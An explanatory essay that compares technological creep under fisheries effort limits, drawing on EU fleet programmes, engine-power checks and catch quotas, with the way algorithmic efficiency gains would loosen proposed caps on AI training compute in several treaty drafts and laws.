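Bans can also make fishing more expensive. Australia's old ban on towing four prawn nets forced boats to burn more fuel. But banning a device would cost the fishery as a whole less than the extra income the device brings its owner. If a buoy helps one boat catch tuna that another would have caught the next week, the fishery gains little beyond a shorter search, and it may lose if the buoy helps the fleet deplete the stock.

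The law that blocked innovation in the Dutch herring fishery from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century shows how much progress a long ban can prevent. If boats could otherwise have improved by just 0.5% a year, each would have become about 4.5 times as effective over 300 years. That rate is only illustrative, and progress before engines may have been slower. The total catch could not have stayed 4.5 times as large indefinitely, because the herring stock would have limited it. The ban's main effect was probably that the Dutch needed more boats and labour to catch the same fish.

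Limiting how much of a technology each boat may use is less drastic. The Indian Ocean's limit on active buoys, originally 300 per vessel, will be 225 by January 2028. The remaining buoys would have to become a third more useful on average to make up for the cut, which would take about ten years if buoys improved by 3% a year. It could happen sooner, because owners can give up their least productive buoys first.

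Sharing buoy data also weakens the limit. Under the 2028 limit of 225 buoys per boat, ten boats that pool their data could each follow 2,250. The rule may therefore encourage owners to cooperate, which would raise each boat's catchability without adding any buoys.

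## Effort limits that failed or were replaced by catch quotas

*Technological Development and Fisheries Management*, by Eigaard and colleagues, found that managers often ignore technological creep. Creep may be part of the reason when an effort limit fails to protect a stock, but many failed limits were also too generous from the start, full of exemptions or poorly enforced. Any of these faults can keep fishing pressure too high even without new equipment.

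### The European Union's fleet programmes

From 1983 to 2002, the European Union (EU) and its predecessor ran a series of programmes that set targets for reducing the engine power and gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) of national fishing fleets. In 2002 the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded that the programmes had failed to stop the fleet's effective capacity from growing.

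The European Court of Auditors (2011), in *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets*, reports that the fleets of the 12 countries that were members in 1992 lost 29% of their tonnage and engine power between 1992 and 2008. It uses a Commission estimate that technology made vessels about 3% better at catching fish each year, which compounds to 60% over 16 years. Together, these figures imply that the smaller fleet could catch about 14% more in 2008 than the larger fleet could in 1992 (1.60 × 0.71 = 1.14).

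That result depends heavily on the 3% creep rate. If creep had been about 2.2% a year, effective capacity would have stayed level. At 1.4%, the database estimate for industrial fleets, capacity would have fallen by about 11%. The auditors' estimate is therefore good evidence that creep cancelled most or all of the reduction, but weaker evidence that capacity rose.

The programmes had problems besides creep. For the fourth programme, which began in 1997, the Commission proposed cuts in fishing effort averaging about 15% over five years. Most governments wanted to weight the cuts by what each group of vessels caught, so that a group taking few fish from the most depleted stocks had to give up little. The European Commission (2000) calculated that the weighting reduced the overall cut to about 5%. The table shows how effective effort would have changed under each target, and under the fall in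 engine power that the European Parliament (2002) recorded for those five years.

| Change over five years | Without creep | With creep of 1.4% a year | With creep of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort cut the Commission proposed | −15% | −9% | −1% |
| Effort cut governments adopted | −5% | +2% | +10% |
| Actual change in engine power | −5.9% | +1% | +9% |

At 3% creep, even the Commission's proposal would have done little more than hold fishing pressure steady. The weaker target would not have achieved that even if every country had met it in full. The governments' bargaining accounted for about ten percentage points of the shortfall, and a better estimate of creep would not have removed that part.

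Enforcement was poor too. The European Parliament (2002) regretted that most member states had again missed their objectives and asked for more effective penalties. Yet according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Agenda 2000* (2000) file, by January 2000 the fleet as a whole was already 17% below its final target for tonnage and 6% below its final target for power. These findings are compatible because the whole fleet can meet its target even when many national fleets miss theirs.

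Officials were not sure how big the fleet was. Recorded tonnage was down by about 82,000 after three years of the programme but by only 38,000 after five, a difference of about 2% of the fleet. Some of the difference may be real growth, and some may come from countries remeasuring their vessels, which Parliament was still urging them to finish.

After 2002 each country had a ceiling on its fleet, and a new vessel could enter only if an equal amount of tonnage and power left. These ceilings soon stopped constraining the fleet. The Court of Auditors found that by the end of 2009 the fleet's tonnage was 27% below one set of ceilings and 10% below the other. Lowering the tighter set by 3% a year to allow for creep would have taken more than three years to affect a country with the average 10% of slack, though fleets closer to their ceilings would have been affected sooner. The EU also paid for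 new onboard equipment on condition that it did not help vessels catch more fish, but the auditors found that some of it could. The European Commission later accepted that tonnage and engine power do not capture technical progress, but the EU still measures its fleet by both.

### Days at sea for cod

In 2003 the EU began to limit the days vessels could spend at sea with gear that catches cod in the North Sea and nearby waters. From 2009 it gave each country a pool of kilowatt-days (engine power multiplied by days at sea) for each type of gear. The pools shrank while the stocks were in poor condition, but a country could give extra kilowatt-days to vessels that avoided cod.

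Such an exemption can be sound. If a modified net halves the cod caught per day, a boat can fish twice as many days and take the same share of the stock. The exemption becomes a loophole when the net catches more cod in practice than it did in trials, or when crews stop using it properly. The EU dropped the cod effort limits in late 2016 and kept its catch quotas. North Sea cod had partly recovered by then, but later declined again. Quotas, effort limits and vessel scrapping had all applied at once, so the recovery is poor evidence for any one of them.

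The Faroe Islands relied on fishing days much more completely. After a short experiment with catch quotas, they divided the fleet into groups in 1996 and gave each group a number of days, which owners could trade within limits. They aimed to take about a third of the cod, haddock and saithe each year, equivalent to an instantaneous fishing mortality of 0.45. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments in the region, considered 0.35 the precautionary maximum for the main cod stock. The target was therefore almost 30% above that maximum before any creep. Creep of 3% a year would take between eight and nine years to produce a gap that large.

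The Faroes also allotted more days than the boats used, so modest cuts in the allotment did not necessarily reduce fishing. The cod stock did well in the first years, then fell to very low levels in the late 2000s. Creep probably contributed, but catchability there also changes for non-technological reasons. When natural food is scarce, cod take baited hooks more readily, so a longliner's day can remove a larger share of the stock just when the fish are growing poorly. Correcting for creep by a fixed percentage each year would not account for this. The Faroese reformed their fisheries law in 2017 after a long dispute over who should hold fishing rights, but fishing days still limited boats fishing for cod in home waters in the early 2020s.

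New England gave up effort limits. Federal regulators began restricting days at sea for groundfish, a group that includes cod, haddock and flounders, in 1994 and made further large cuts in 1996 and 2004. In 2006 they began to count each day twice in some areas where stocks were weak. Such a rule halves the permitted effort in those areas, which offsets more than 20 years of technical progress at 3% creep a year, but it does not address progress after that.

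Under New England's days-at-sea system, regulators also limited the cod a boat could land per trip or per day, and crews threw back what they caught above the limit. The system's defenders usually attribute such discarding to quotas. In 2010, most of the fleet moved to group catch shares. Each group, called a sector, received a share of the annual catch limit for most stocks, based on its members' past catches, and its boats no longer had to count groundfish days. A 2006 federal law requiring annual catch limits was a large part of the reason for the change, so creep alone does not explain it.

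Cod did not recover under catch limits. A 2014 federal assessment put the spawning stock in the Gulf of Maine at 3–4% of its target. Earlier assessments had overestimated the stock, so the quotas had been too high, and warming water may have made recovery harder. The quotas also gave owners a reason to misreport their catch. In 2017 Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fleets in the region, pleaded guilty to passing off more than 350 tonnes of fish as other species. Haddock on Georges Bank had recovered strongly while the effort limits were still in force.

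### Engines stronger than their certificates

A limit in kilowatt-days works only if officials know each vessel's engine power. In 2019 the European Commission published a study for which consultants measured engine power aboard 68 fishing vessels in 14 countries. They temporarily fixed strain gauges to the propeller shaft to measure torque, the twisting force on it, and used a second instrument to measure its rotational speed (Siggins, 2019, *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power*). Torque multiplied by rotational speed gives power. They took readings while vessels steamed at full engine speed and while they fished or pulled against a load.

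Measured power exceeded certified power in 51% of the checks, as Changeur, in *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*, reported. Another 16% of vessels showed indirect signs of breaking the rules, such as broken or mismatched seals, and the remaining 35% showed none. (The three figures add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably through rounding.)

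The 51% figure does not apply directly to the whole European fleet. The Commission had asked the consultants to follow up complaints about some Spanish vessels and one Irish one, which would raise the share. Several problems with the inspections lowered it. The checks were supposed to be unannounced, but the consultants suspected that local authorities had warned Irish owners in advance. On one Irish boat they found signs that someone had altered the engine settings before the inspection, and its master refused to run the propeller above 72% of its pitch. A French vessel evaded inspection, and repeated attempts to inspect boats in Greece failed.

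The usual way to hide engine power is to misuse derating, a legitimate practice that limits a large engine's output by changing its parts, fuel supply or electronic settings. Under EU rules, officials may certify the lower figure only if the engine cannot exceed it. The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) therefore recommends testing an engine before installation, sealing its settings and testing it again at sea. Without those steps, someone can restore the original power after the certificate is issued.

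The campaign group Oceana (2025) alleged much wider fraud in the Spanish Mediterranean. It analysed 50 trawlers and purse seiners and concluded that 94% appeared to have more engine power than their certificates stated and 20% exceeded the legal maximum for their type. Oceana wants stricter limits, and it sampled only two kinds of vessel, both of which need powerful engines, so the 94% is best treated as an allegation about those boats. The figure is consistent, though, with the serious cases the Commission's consultants found in Spain.

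False certificates and creep both raise effective effort above what the regulator intended, but the excess from a false certificate doesn't grow if the owner always understates the engine's power by the same amount. Suppose a boat certified at 400 kilowatts really has 500. In 100 days it uses 40,000 kilowatt-days on paper and 50,000 in fact, so its actual effort is 25% too high every year. Cutting the limit by 3% a year would offset creep of about 3% but would not reduce the 25% excess.

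Correcting the fraud can also distort measurements of creep. If inspectors made every owner in such a fleet certify the true engine power, recorded effort would jump by 25% with no change in actual fishing. Recorded catch per kilowatt-day would drop by 20%, and an analyst who did not know why might conclude that the boats had become less effective or that the stock had shrunk.

Since the study, the European Commission has opened formal talks with governments over engine checks, including 15 that could lead to legal action. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that many countries have stepped up their checks. From 10 January 2028, vessels at high risk of breaking the rules must carry devices that record engine power continuously. If the devices are hard to tamper with, they would close most of this enforcement gap on those vessels, but sonar,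 nets and skill could still improve.

### What a catch quota changes

The standard remedy for creep is to limit catch rather than effort, as Western Australia did for rock lobster in 2010. In the catch equation, a quota fixes C, so fishing mortality is C ÷ B and catchability no longer appears in it.

The fleet from the first example, with a stock of 100,000 tonnes, needs 10,000 days to catch a quota of 20,000 tonnes. After ten years of 3% creep, the same quota takes about 7,440 days if the stock has not changed. The owners stop fishing earlier or sell some of their boats, so better technology saves fuel and wages without increasing the catch. Under an effort limit, the regulator would have had to keep cutting days to stop the catch from rising.

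If owners can trade their quotas, they also have a reason to scrap surplus boats. The Court of Auditors cites Denmark, which introduced tradeable quotas for most of its fleet and saw tonnage fall by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without paying owners to leave. The auditors caution that Danish fisheries differ from the mixed fisheries elsewhere in the EU.

A catch quota can still be set too high. Scientists often estimate the stock from catch rates, so creep can inflate the estimate and, with it, the quota. Politics can inflate the quota more. According to the Court of Auditors, quotas in the north-east Atlantic exceeded the levels needed to sustain catches by 59% in 2005 and by 34% in 2010. Ten years of creep at 3% a year would also add up to 34%, but ministers produced that excess in a single round of negotiations.

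The auditors blame part of this excess on the size of the fleet. Owners with more capacity than they can use press their governments for larger quotas, and some fish illegally. Technological creep adds to that capacity, so it can indirectly weaken a catch quota even though the quota doesn't depend on catchability (q).

The other weakness of catch quotas is that they depend on accurate records of the catch. Since 2019 EU vessels have had to land nearly all their catch of quota species instead of discarding the surplus. The European Commission's 2026 report describes extensive illegal and undocumented discarding in several seas, and little progress in stopping it. It also found ports where operators used unapproved scales, failed to drain water and ice from the fish before weighing them, or made improper deductions from the weight. A boat that under-records its landings by 10% can take about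 11% more fish than its quota allows.

Inspectors working under joint European plans made more than 230,000 inspections between 2020 and 2024 and suspected an infringement in about 8% of them. In the Baltic, misreported catches made up nearly 80% of suspected infringements in 2024. The 8% can't be fairly compared with the 51% from the engine study, because a strain gauge can measure an engine's true power on any day, while an inspector on the quay can't see fish that the crew threw overboard before landing.

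By January 2028, vessels of 18 metres or more that pose a high risk of illegal discarding must carry electronic monitoring systems with video. The Commission considers these systems the most cost-effective way to enforce the rules at sea. Any comparison of quotas with effort limits should include their cost and that of the engine monitoring that begins on the same date.

### Mixed catches and the western Mediterranean

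Squires and colleagues defend effort limits partly by arguing that separate quotas for each species work badly where one net catches many species. Suppose a trawl brings up three tonnes of haddock for every tonne of cod, and the quotas are 3,000 tonnes of haddock and 500 tonnes of cod. The fleet fills its cod quota when it has caught only 1,500 tonnes of haddock. It can then stop and leave half its haddock quota uncaught, or carry on and discard up to 500 tonnes of cod.

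An effort limit removes the legal pressure to discard, but the regulator still has to choose between protecting the cod and allowing the full haddock catch. If boats had enough days to catch all the haddock, they would also catch 1,000 tonnes of cod, twice the safe amount. Half as many days would protect the cod but leave some of the haddock uncaught. Under an effort limit, cod caught above the safe amount would at least be landed, sold and recorded. This can be a considerable advantage in a fishery with dozens of species and little money for stock assessments, but it doesn't help a weak stock unless the regulator sets the days low enough.

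Trawlers from Spain, France and Italy catch hake, red mullet, Norway lobster and several kinds of shrimp in the western Mediterranean. A 2019 EU plan introduced limits on their fishing days to bring the main stocks to sustainable fishing levels by 2025 at the latest. In a statement published by EU Reporter (2019), Oceana cited assessments that put fishing at up to 15 times the sustainable level for hake, six times for red mullet and five times for Norway lobster.

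The plan provided for a 10% cut in 2020, its first year, and up to 30% more over the next four years. The cuts were small relative to those assessments.

| Stock | Fishing pressure compared with sustainable level, 2019 | Cut needed | Pressure left after a 40% cut | The same, with five years of 3% creep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hake (worst case) | 15 times | 93% | 9 times | 10.4 times |
| Red mullet | 6 times | 83% | 3.6 times | 4.2 times |
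| Norway lobster | 5 times | 80% | 3 times | 3.5 times |

These figures assume that fishing pressure falls in proportion to days, and the hake figure is the highest that Oceana cited, so they show the rough scale of the problem and are not forecasts. Creep makes each result about 16% worse, but the gap between the cuts governments would accept and the cuts the stocks needed has a much larger effect.

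For 2025, ministers agreed to reduce trawling days by 66%, but countries could give days back to vessels that took measures such as fitting more selective nets. As with the cod exemptions, this protects the stock only if the new nets reduce the catch of vulnerable fish by as much as the extra days increase it. Trawlers in the region still had day limits in 2026. If Oceana's allegations about engines are even partly right, some of those days involve more engine power than the records show.

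In its communication on fishing opportunities for 2027, the European Commission (2026) credits decisions on quotas and fishing effort with progress towards sustainable fishing across the EU, but it now says these decisions cannot secure the stocks by themselves while climate change and other pressures continue.

### Better technology under weak rules

Even a regulator who corrected perfectly for creep could lose control of a fishery if enforcement stayed the same while technology improved. Scherrer and Galbraith reach this conclusion with the simulations introduced earlier. In simplified form, fishing effort in the model changes according to this rule:

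change in effort = e^(−S) × (pull of profit) + (1 − e^(−S)) × (pull towards the target)

S is the strength of enforcement. When S is 0, only profit matters, and boats keep arriving as long as fishing is profitable. Profit has about 5% of its original weight when S is 3, which the researchers call weak regulation, and about 0.005% when S is 10, or strong regulation. The target is the effort that would produce the largest sustainable catch, corrected every year for creep. Regulation begins in each place only after the catch has fallen below 75% of its historical peak.

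Even 5% annual creep steadily increases the incentive to exceed an effort target. The profit from a unit of effort is pqB − c, where p is the price of fish, q the share of the stock that the unit catches, B the size of the stock, and c the cost of the unit. As q rises, each unit earns more, so more boats exceed the target, and each of them also takes a larger share of the stock. If costs were small and the stock stayed the same size, the excess fishing mortality would grow with the square of q. At 5% creep, q rises about 11-fold in 50 years and its square about 130-fold. In practice the shrinking stock holds profits back, but by then the fishery is already damaged.

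Scherrer and Galbraith ran the model to 2100 with creep continuing at 5% a year and severe climate change. With no regulation, the world's catch falls by 60% from its peak by mid-century. With strong regulation, it levels off by 2050 at about 150 million tonnes a year, give or take 50 million. Weak regulation produces almost the same catch as strong regulation until mid-century, but the catch then falls to about 50 million tonnes a year by 2100, when less than 3% of the original weight of fish remains.

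Fish stocks under weak and strong regulation begin to diverge early in the century, decades before catches do. Even strong regulation keeps the total weight of fish near 30% of its original level only until the last decades of the century, when the weight begins to fall. The researchers compare this to the Red Queen's race, in which a runner has to keep running to stay in the same place. By the rough reasoning above, S would have to rise by about 0.1 every year to keep the excess from growing.

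In a second set of runs, technology stops improving in 2020, and the difference between weak and strong regulation becomes small. Strong regulation still yields about 30% more catch than no regulation at the end of the century, and about twice the weight of fish. In this model, mediocre enforcement leads to disaster because technology keeps improving.

That finding follows partly from the assumption that S stays constant while the temptation to overfish grows. Real regulators can respond, and satellites and cameras may make enforcement cheaper as boats improve. The 5% rate is also at the high end of the estimates for creep. S has no direct, measurable counterpart in a real fishery, so the projected dates should not be taken literally.

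The researchers compared the model with Alaska, where regulators rely mainly on strict catch quotas. Since the late 1980s, fishing mortality there has stayed near 30% of the level that would give the largest sustainable catch, even though boats have improved. The model reproduces this record only when S is about 10. At lower values, simulated fishing pressure drifts away from the target within the same few decades.

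## Efficiency gains in AI compute caps: the rules and the arithmetic

A fixed cap on training computation would loosen every year, as a fixed number of fishing days does, because better methods get more out of the same amount. Proposals for such caps generally allow for changing the limit as methods improve, but none specifies how fast it should fall, and no government has put any of these caps into force.

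### What the drafts say about better methods

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was far too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should put a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training and "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He did not say where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall.

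Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, turned the idea into draft articles. Countries would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Miotti writes that dangerous AI "will require fewer computing resources over time", and the parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's level. They would still have to negotiate the international agency that would adjust both figures. *Taking control* (2023) builds on Miotti's draft. It proposes that the United States and the United Kingdom start with national caps, and that treaty members also discuss changes every year.

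Members must meet every year to discuss the cap, but they don't have to lower it. If they can't agree, the old cap stays in place and legal training runs keep getting more capable. As a backstop, Miotti's draft bans human-level AI outright, however little computation it takes, but an inspector can check compliance with that ban only by testing a finished model.

Lowering the figure would also cause a problem that the draft doesn't address. The draft bans possessing and using systems above the threshold, as well as developing them. If members lowered the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the treaty, read literally, would outlaw a model legally trained the year before with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, although the model had not improved. Owners of such models would have good reason to oppose every cut. A falling cap makes more sense if it applies only to new training runs.

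*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes caps on both training and running AI. The limits would start at 10²⁷ FLOP in total, more than any developer had used by March 2025, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Both would be "adjustable as appropriate". According to its *Appendixes*, an international agency could lower the limit "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms", or raise it if that proved safe.

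Aguirre cites research that found the computation needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems gained efficiency that fast, he writes, a computation limit would not be useful "for very long". He therefore supplements the limit with strict legal liability and safety rules based on what a system can do.

The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². People could keep using models from before the agreement, including larger ones, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

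A technical body would propose changes to these figures. In an emergency its director could change them at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If training became 3 times more efficient each year, efficiency would rise about 9% in 30 days, so the emergency power is easily fast enough to keep up with steady improvement. It will probably be harder to get two rival governments to agree on repeated cuts.

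In addition to those cuts, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They argue that capability comes from both computation and algorithms, so a limit on one leaves the other free to improve. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. In terms of the catch equation, these rules would limit q as well as E, as the Dutch did when they banned new methods in the herring fishery.

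Drafts with the same figures can differ in how strictly they apply them. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, another version of the MIRI article on training, sets the same FLOP limits but would let a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

| Draft | Cap on training | Cap on running | How the cap would change |
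|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No figure | None | Downward over the years |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | None | Yearly review, then adjustment by an agency |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | An agency may lower or raise it |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | None | A technical body proposes, and the US and China can veto |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reviews ways to enforce limits of this kind, including export controls, licences and hardware restrictions. If the limit were built into the hardware, regulators would also need a secure way to lower it on chips that had already left the factory.

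### What counts towards the cap

As with days and sets in fishing, the way a regulator counts FLOP affects how much progress escapes a compute cap.

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. Aguirre would count the larger model's training towards the smaller model's total, so a model trained with 10²³ FLOP on the output of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would count as slightly more than 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues count the run that adjusts the model's own parameters, so the same model would apparently count as 10²³, although the list of approved techniques could exclude distillation. Distillation could therefore cause creep under Scher and colleagues' rule, but not under Aguirre's.

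Aguirre's method leaves a different gap: if a company trains several models and discards all but one, the discarded trials don't count. A company could run any number of experiments, each below the cap, to find a better training recipe, then use it for a final run just under the limit. Boat owners in British Columbia did something similar when they put money into gear after the government limited tonnage.

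Developers have also learned to train models with shorter, less precise numbers, which let chips perform more operations per second. Scher and colleagues convert operations to a 16-bit standard but use the raw count if that is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no conversion. If regulators decided that four 8-bit operations equalled one 32-bit operation, a developer could perform four times as many operations under the same cap by using 8-bit numbers.

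Computation spent after training can also make a model more useful, such as by letting it work on a problem for longer. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the computation used for an answer, including the computation that produces it. A system running at his maximum speed would take about 116 days to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues don't cap the computation used to run existing models, because they want to stop dangerous models from being trained. They acknowledge that new methods for making much better use of computation after training would be a major risk to their agreement.

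### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Several laws already set thresholds in FLOP, but these trigger extra obligations and don't cap training. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can amend the threshold, and Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons to do so.

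California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish safety information and report critical incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. By January 2027 and annually after that, a state department is due to recommend whether to update the definitions. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties at the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2023 US executive order, which also used the 10²⁶ figure, is no longer in force.

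*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for potentially risky models, and notes that treaty proposals generally set lower ones. A filter can tolerate more error than a cap because its errors are easier to remedy. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if other evidence shows that it is as capable as models above that line, and a developer whose harmless model lands above it has to do paperwork but can keep the model.

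Efficiency gains still weaken these laws. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold in a year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2026 would take only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by January 2027, when New York's law takes effect. The developer of the later model could stay below the threshold in both states. But companies also keep spending more on their largest training runs, so more models exceed the threshold each year. A regulator might therefore face calls to lower the threshold because it misses capable models, and calls to raise it because it covers too many ordinary ones.

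### How fast efficiency is growing

A regulator needs to know g, the factor by which the computation required for a fixed capability falls each year. If g is 3, a developer needs a third as much computation as a year earlier to produce an equally capable model.

Most of the drafts and commentaries use a yearly efficiency gain of about 3 times, which comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by how well each model predicted text. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of capability halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or a gain of about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Their data end before developers began to use large amounts of computation to train models to reason through problems.

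Progress in that period was also uneven. Scher and colleagues point out that Ho and colleagues credited a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving. That equals about two years of average progress.

A later paper by Ho and others, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses a common scale to compare the capabilities of models that were evaluated on different tests. It estimates that efficiency grows about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation. The few comparisons they found gave rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and they consider this method quite unreliable.

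Comparing models released close together can produce misleading estimates of annual efficiency gains. Suppose a company releases two equally capable models a month apart, and the second took a fifth as much computation. Projecting that gain over a year gives an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times. The paper warns against this kind of error, which is a more extreme version of projecting the gains from GPS across a fishing fleet's whole future.

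MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that recent data pointed to efficiency gains much faster than a factor of 3 a year. In December 2025, MIRI estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

| Estimate | Growth per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | Computation to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 |
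| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | About 6 times (range 1–50) | Computation to reach the same level on a scale built from many tests |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparisons | 2–400 times (median about 10) | Savings between an older model and a later one that matched it |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16–60 times | Computation to catch up with a capability already reached |

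The estimated pace of efficiency gains depends heavily on the level of performance a researcher picks as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) discusses an earlier estimate that the computation needed to match a well-known image recognition model of 2012 halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. The paper finds that the estimated pace might vary by a factor of about ten with an easier or harder target. Easy targets make progress look slow, because even early developers could reach them by using a bit more computation. Old methods might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard target, in which case the saving has no definite size.

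Effective compute is therefore a simplification that treats better methods as if they multiplied computation by one factor, A, for every task and model size. Indian Ocean purse seiners became more effective at different rates for yellowfin and bigeye tuna, and a training method can similarly help a lot with mathematics and little with translation. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill would want the rate for that skill, which may be far from any of the general figures.

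For a cap like MIRI's, the catch-up rate is probably the better guide at first. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and companies would spend the first years under the cap trying to match them. They could study published methods and, if the rules allowed it, train on those models' answers. Once they had caught up, they would have no stronger model to learn from, and progress might slow. But even the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doesn't rule out rates near 50, so this is only a rough guide.

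All of these figures come from years when people did most AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that improving algorithms is largely ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. If it does, g could rise above its historical level.

### Why price is a poor guide to running costs

A cap on running AI needs its own efficiency rate, because a method that saves computation in training may save none when the model answers questions. Estimates of falling prices are easier to find than estimates of falling computation. In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of advanced science questions had been falling about 40-fold a year. For other tasks and levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

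The price of an answer depends on the number of operations it takes, what the provider pays for each operation, and the provider's profit margin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that operations per dollar improve about 1.3 times a year. Suppose that in one year the price of an answer fell 40-fold and competition halved the ratio of price to cost. Cheaper hardware and the lower margin would together account for a factor of 2.6 (1.3 × 2), so the computation per answer would have fallen about 15-fold. The halving is only an illustration, since companies rarely publish such figures.

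The error can also be in the opposite direction. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and models that reason at length write many more tokens for each answer, so the price per token could fall while the computation per answer rose. A regulator using Aguirre's limit would need to measure how many operations a system takes to finish a given task. If that number fell 10-fold, a system running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second could do ten times as much work and still comply.

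Cheaper chips let more people afford to break a cap on training. They don't raise the effective compute allowed under the cap, because a cheaper chip performs the same number of operations. With hardware improving 1.3-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. After three years at that pace, someone could produce an equally capable model for about $17,000.

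### A cap that keeps falling

If the efficiency factor, A, starts at 1 and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches gᵗ after t years. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator has to divide the original cap by the same amount:

cap(t) = cap(0) ÷ gᵗ

Queensland adopted a rule of the same form for its trawlers in 2021. The table applies the formula to different rates, including 3.2% a year, the average Eigaard and colleagues found across fishing studies.

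| Growth in efficiency | A fixed cap yields twice as much after | A 10²⁴ cap would have to reach 10²² after |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% a year | 22 years | 146 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 9.1 months | 5.0 years |
| 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 times a year | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 16 times a year | 3.0 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times a year | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

Monitoring under MIRI's draft begins at 10²² FLOP, a threshold Scher and colleagues chose partly because hobbyists would not reach it by accident. A cap that had fallen that far would prohibit runs that the agreement originally didn't require anyone to report, and monitoring would have to begin lower still. If the regulator kept the two thresholds a hundredfold apart, developers would need approval for any run above 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 28 hours.

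The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to shrink. Scher and colleagues let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At full speed, such a cluster would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes a secret run impractical, but only about a week to perform 10²². To offset efficiency gains, the permitted cluster would have to fall below a single H100 after 2.5 years if efficiency triples each year, after 1.5 years if it grows sixfold, or after one year if it grows 16-fold. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept growing, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them or should want to. This is their main reason for restricting research.

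If those restrictions reduced g from 3 to 1.2, a 10²⁴ cap would take 25 years to fall to 10²², instead of four. Efficiency would still grow by 20% a year, far faster than in fishing, but a regulator would have time to react.

A cap could also start well below the level at which models become dangerous. Each tenfold margin would last 2.1 years if efficiency grew threefold a year, 1.3 years if it grew sixfold, and ten months if it grew 16-fold. MIRI's researchers set their threshold low partly for this reason. They expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. In that time, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would become 3 to 9 times as effective at the threefold rate, and 16 to 256 times as effective at the 16-fold rate. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At the lowest of MIRI's rates for catching up, a developer could match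 it with 10²⁴ FLOP after six months.

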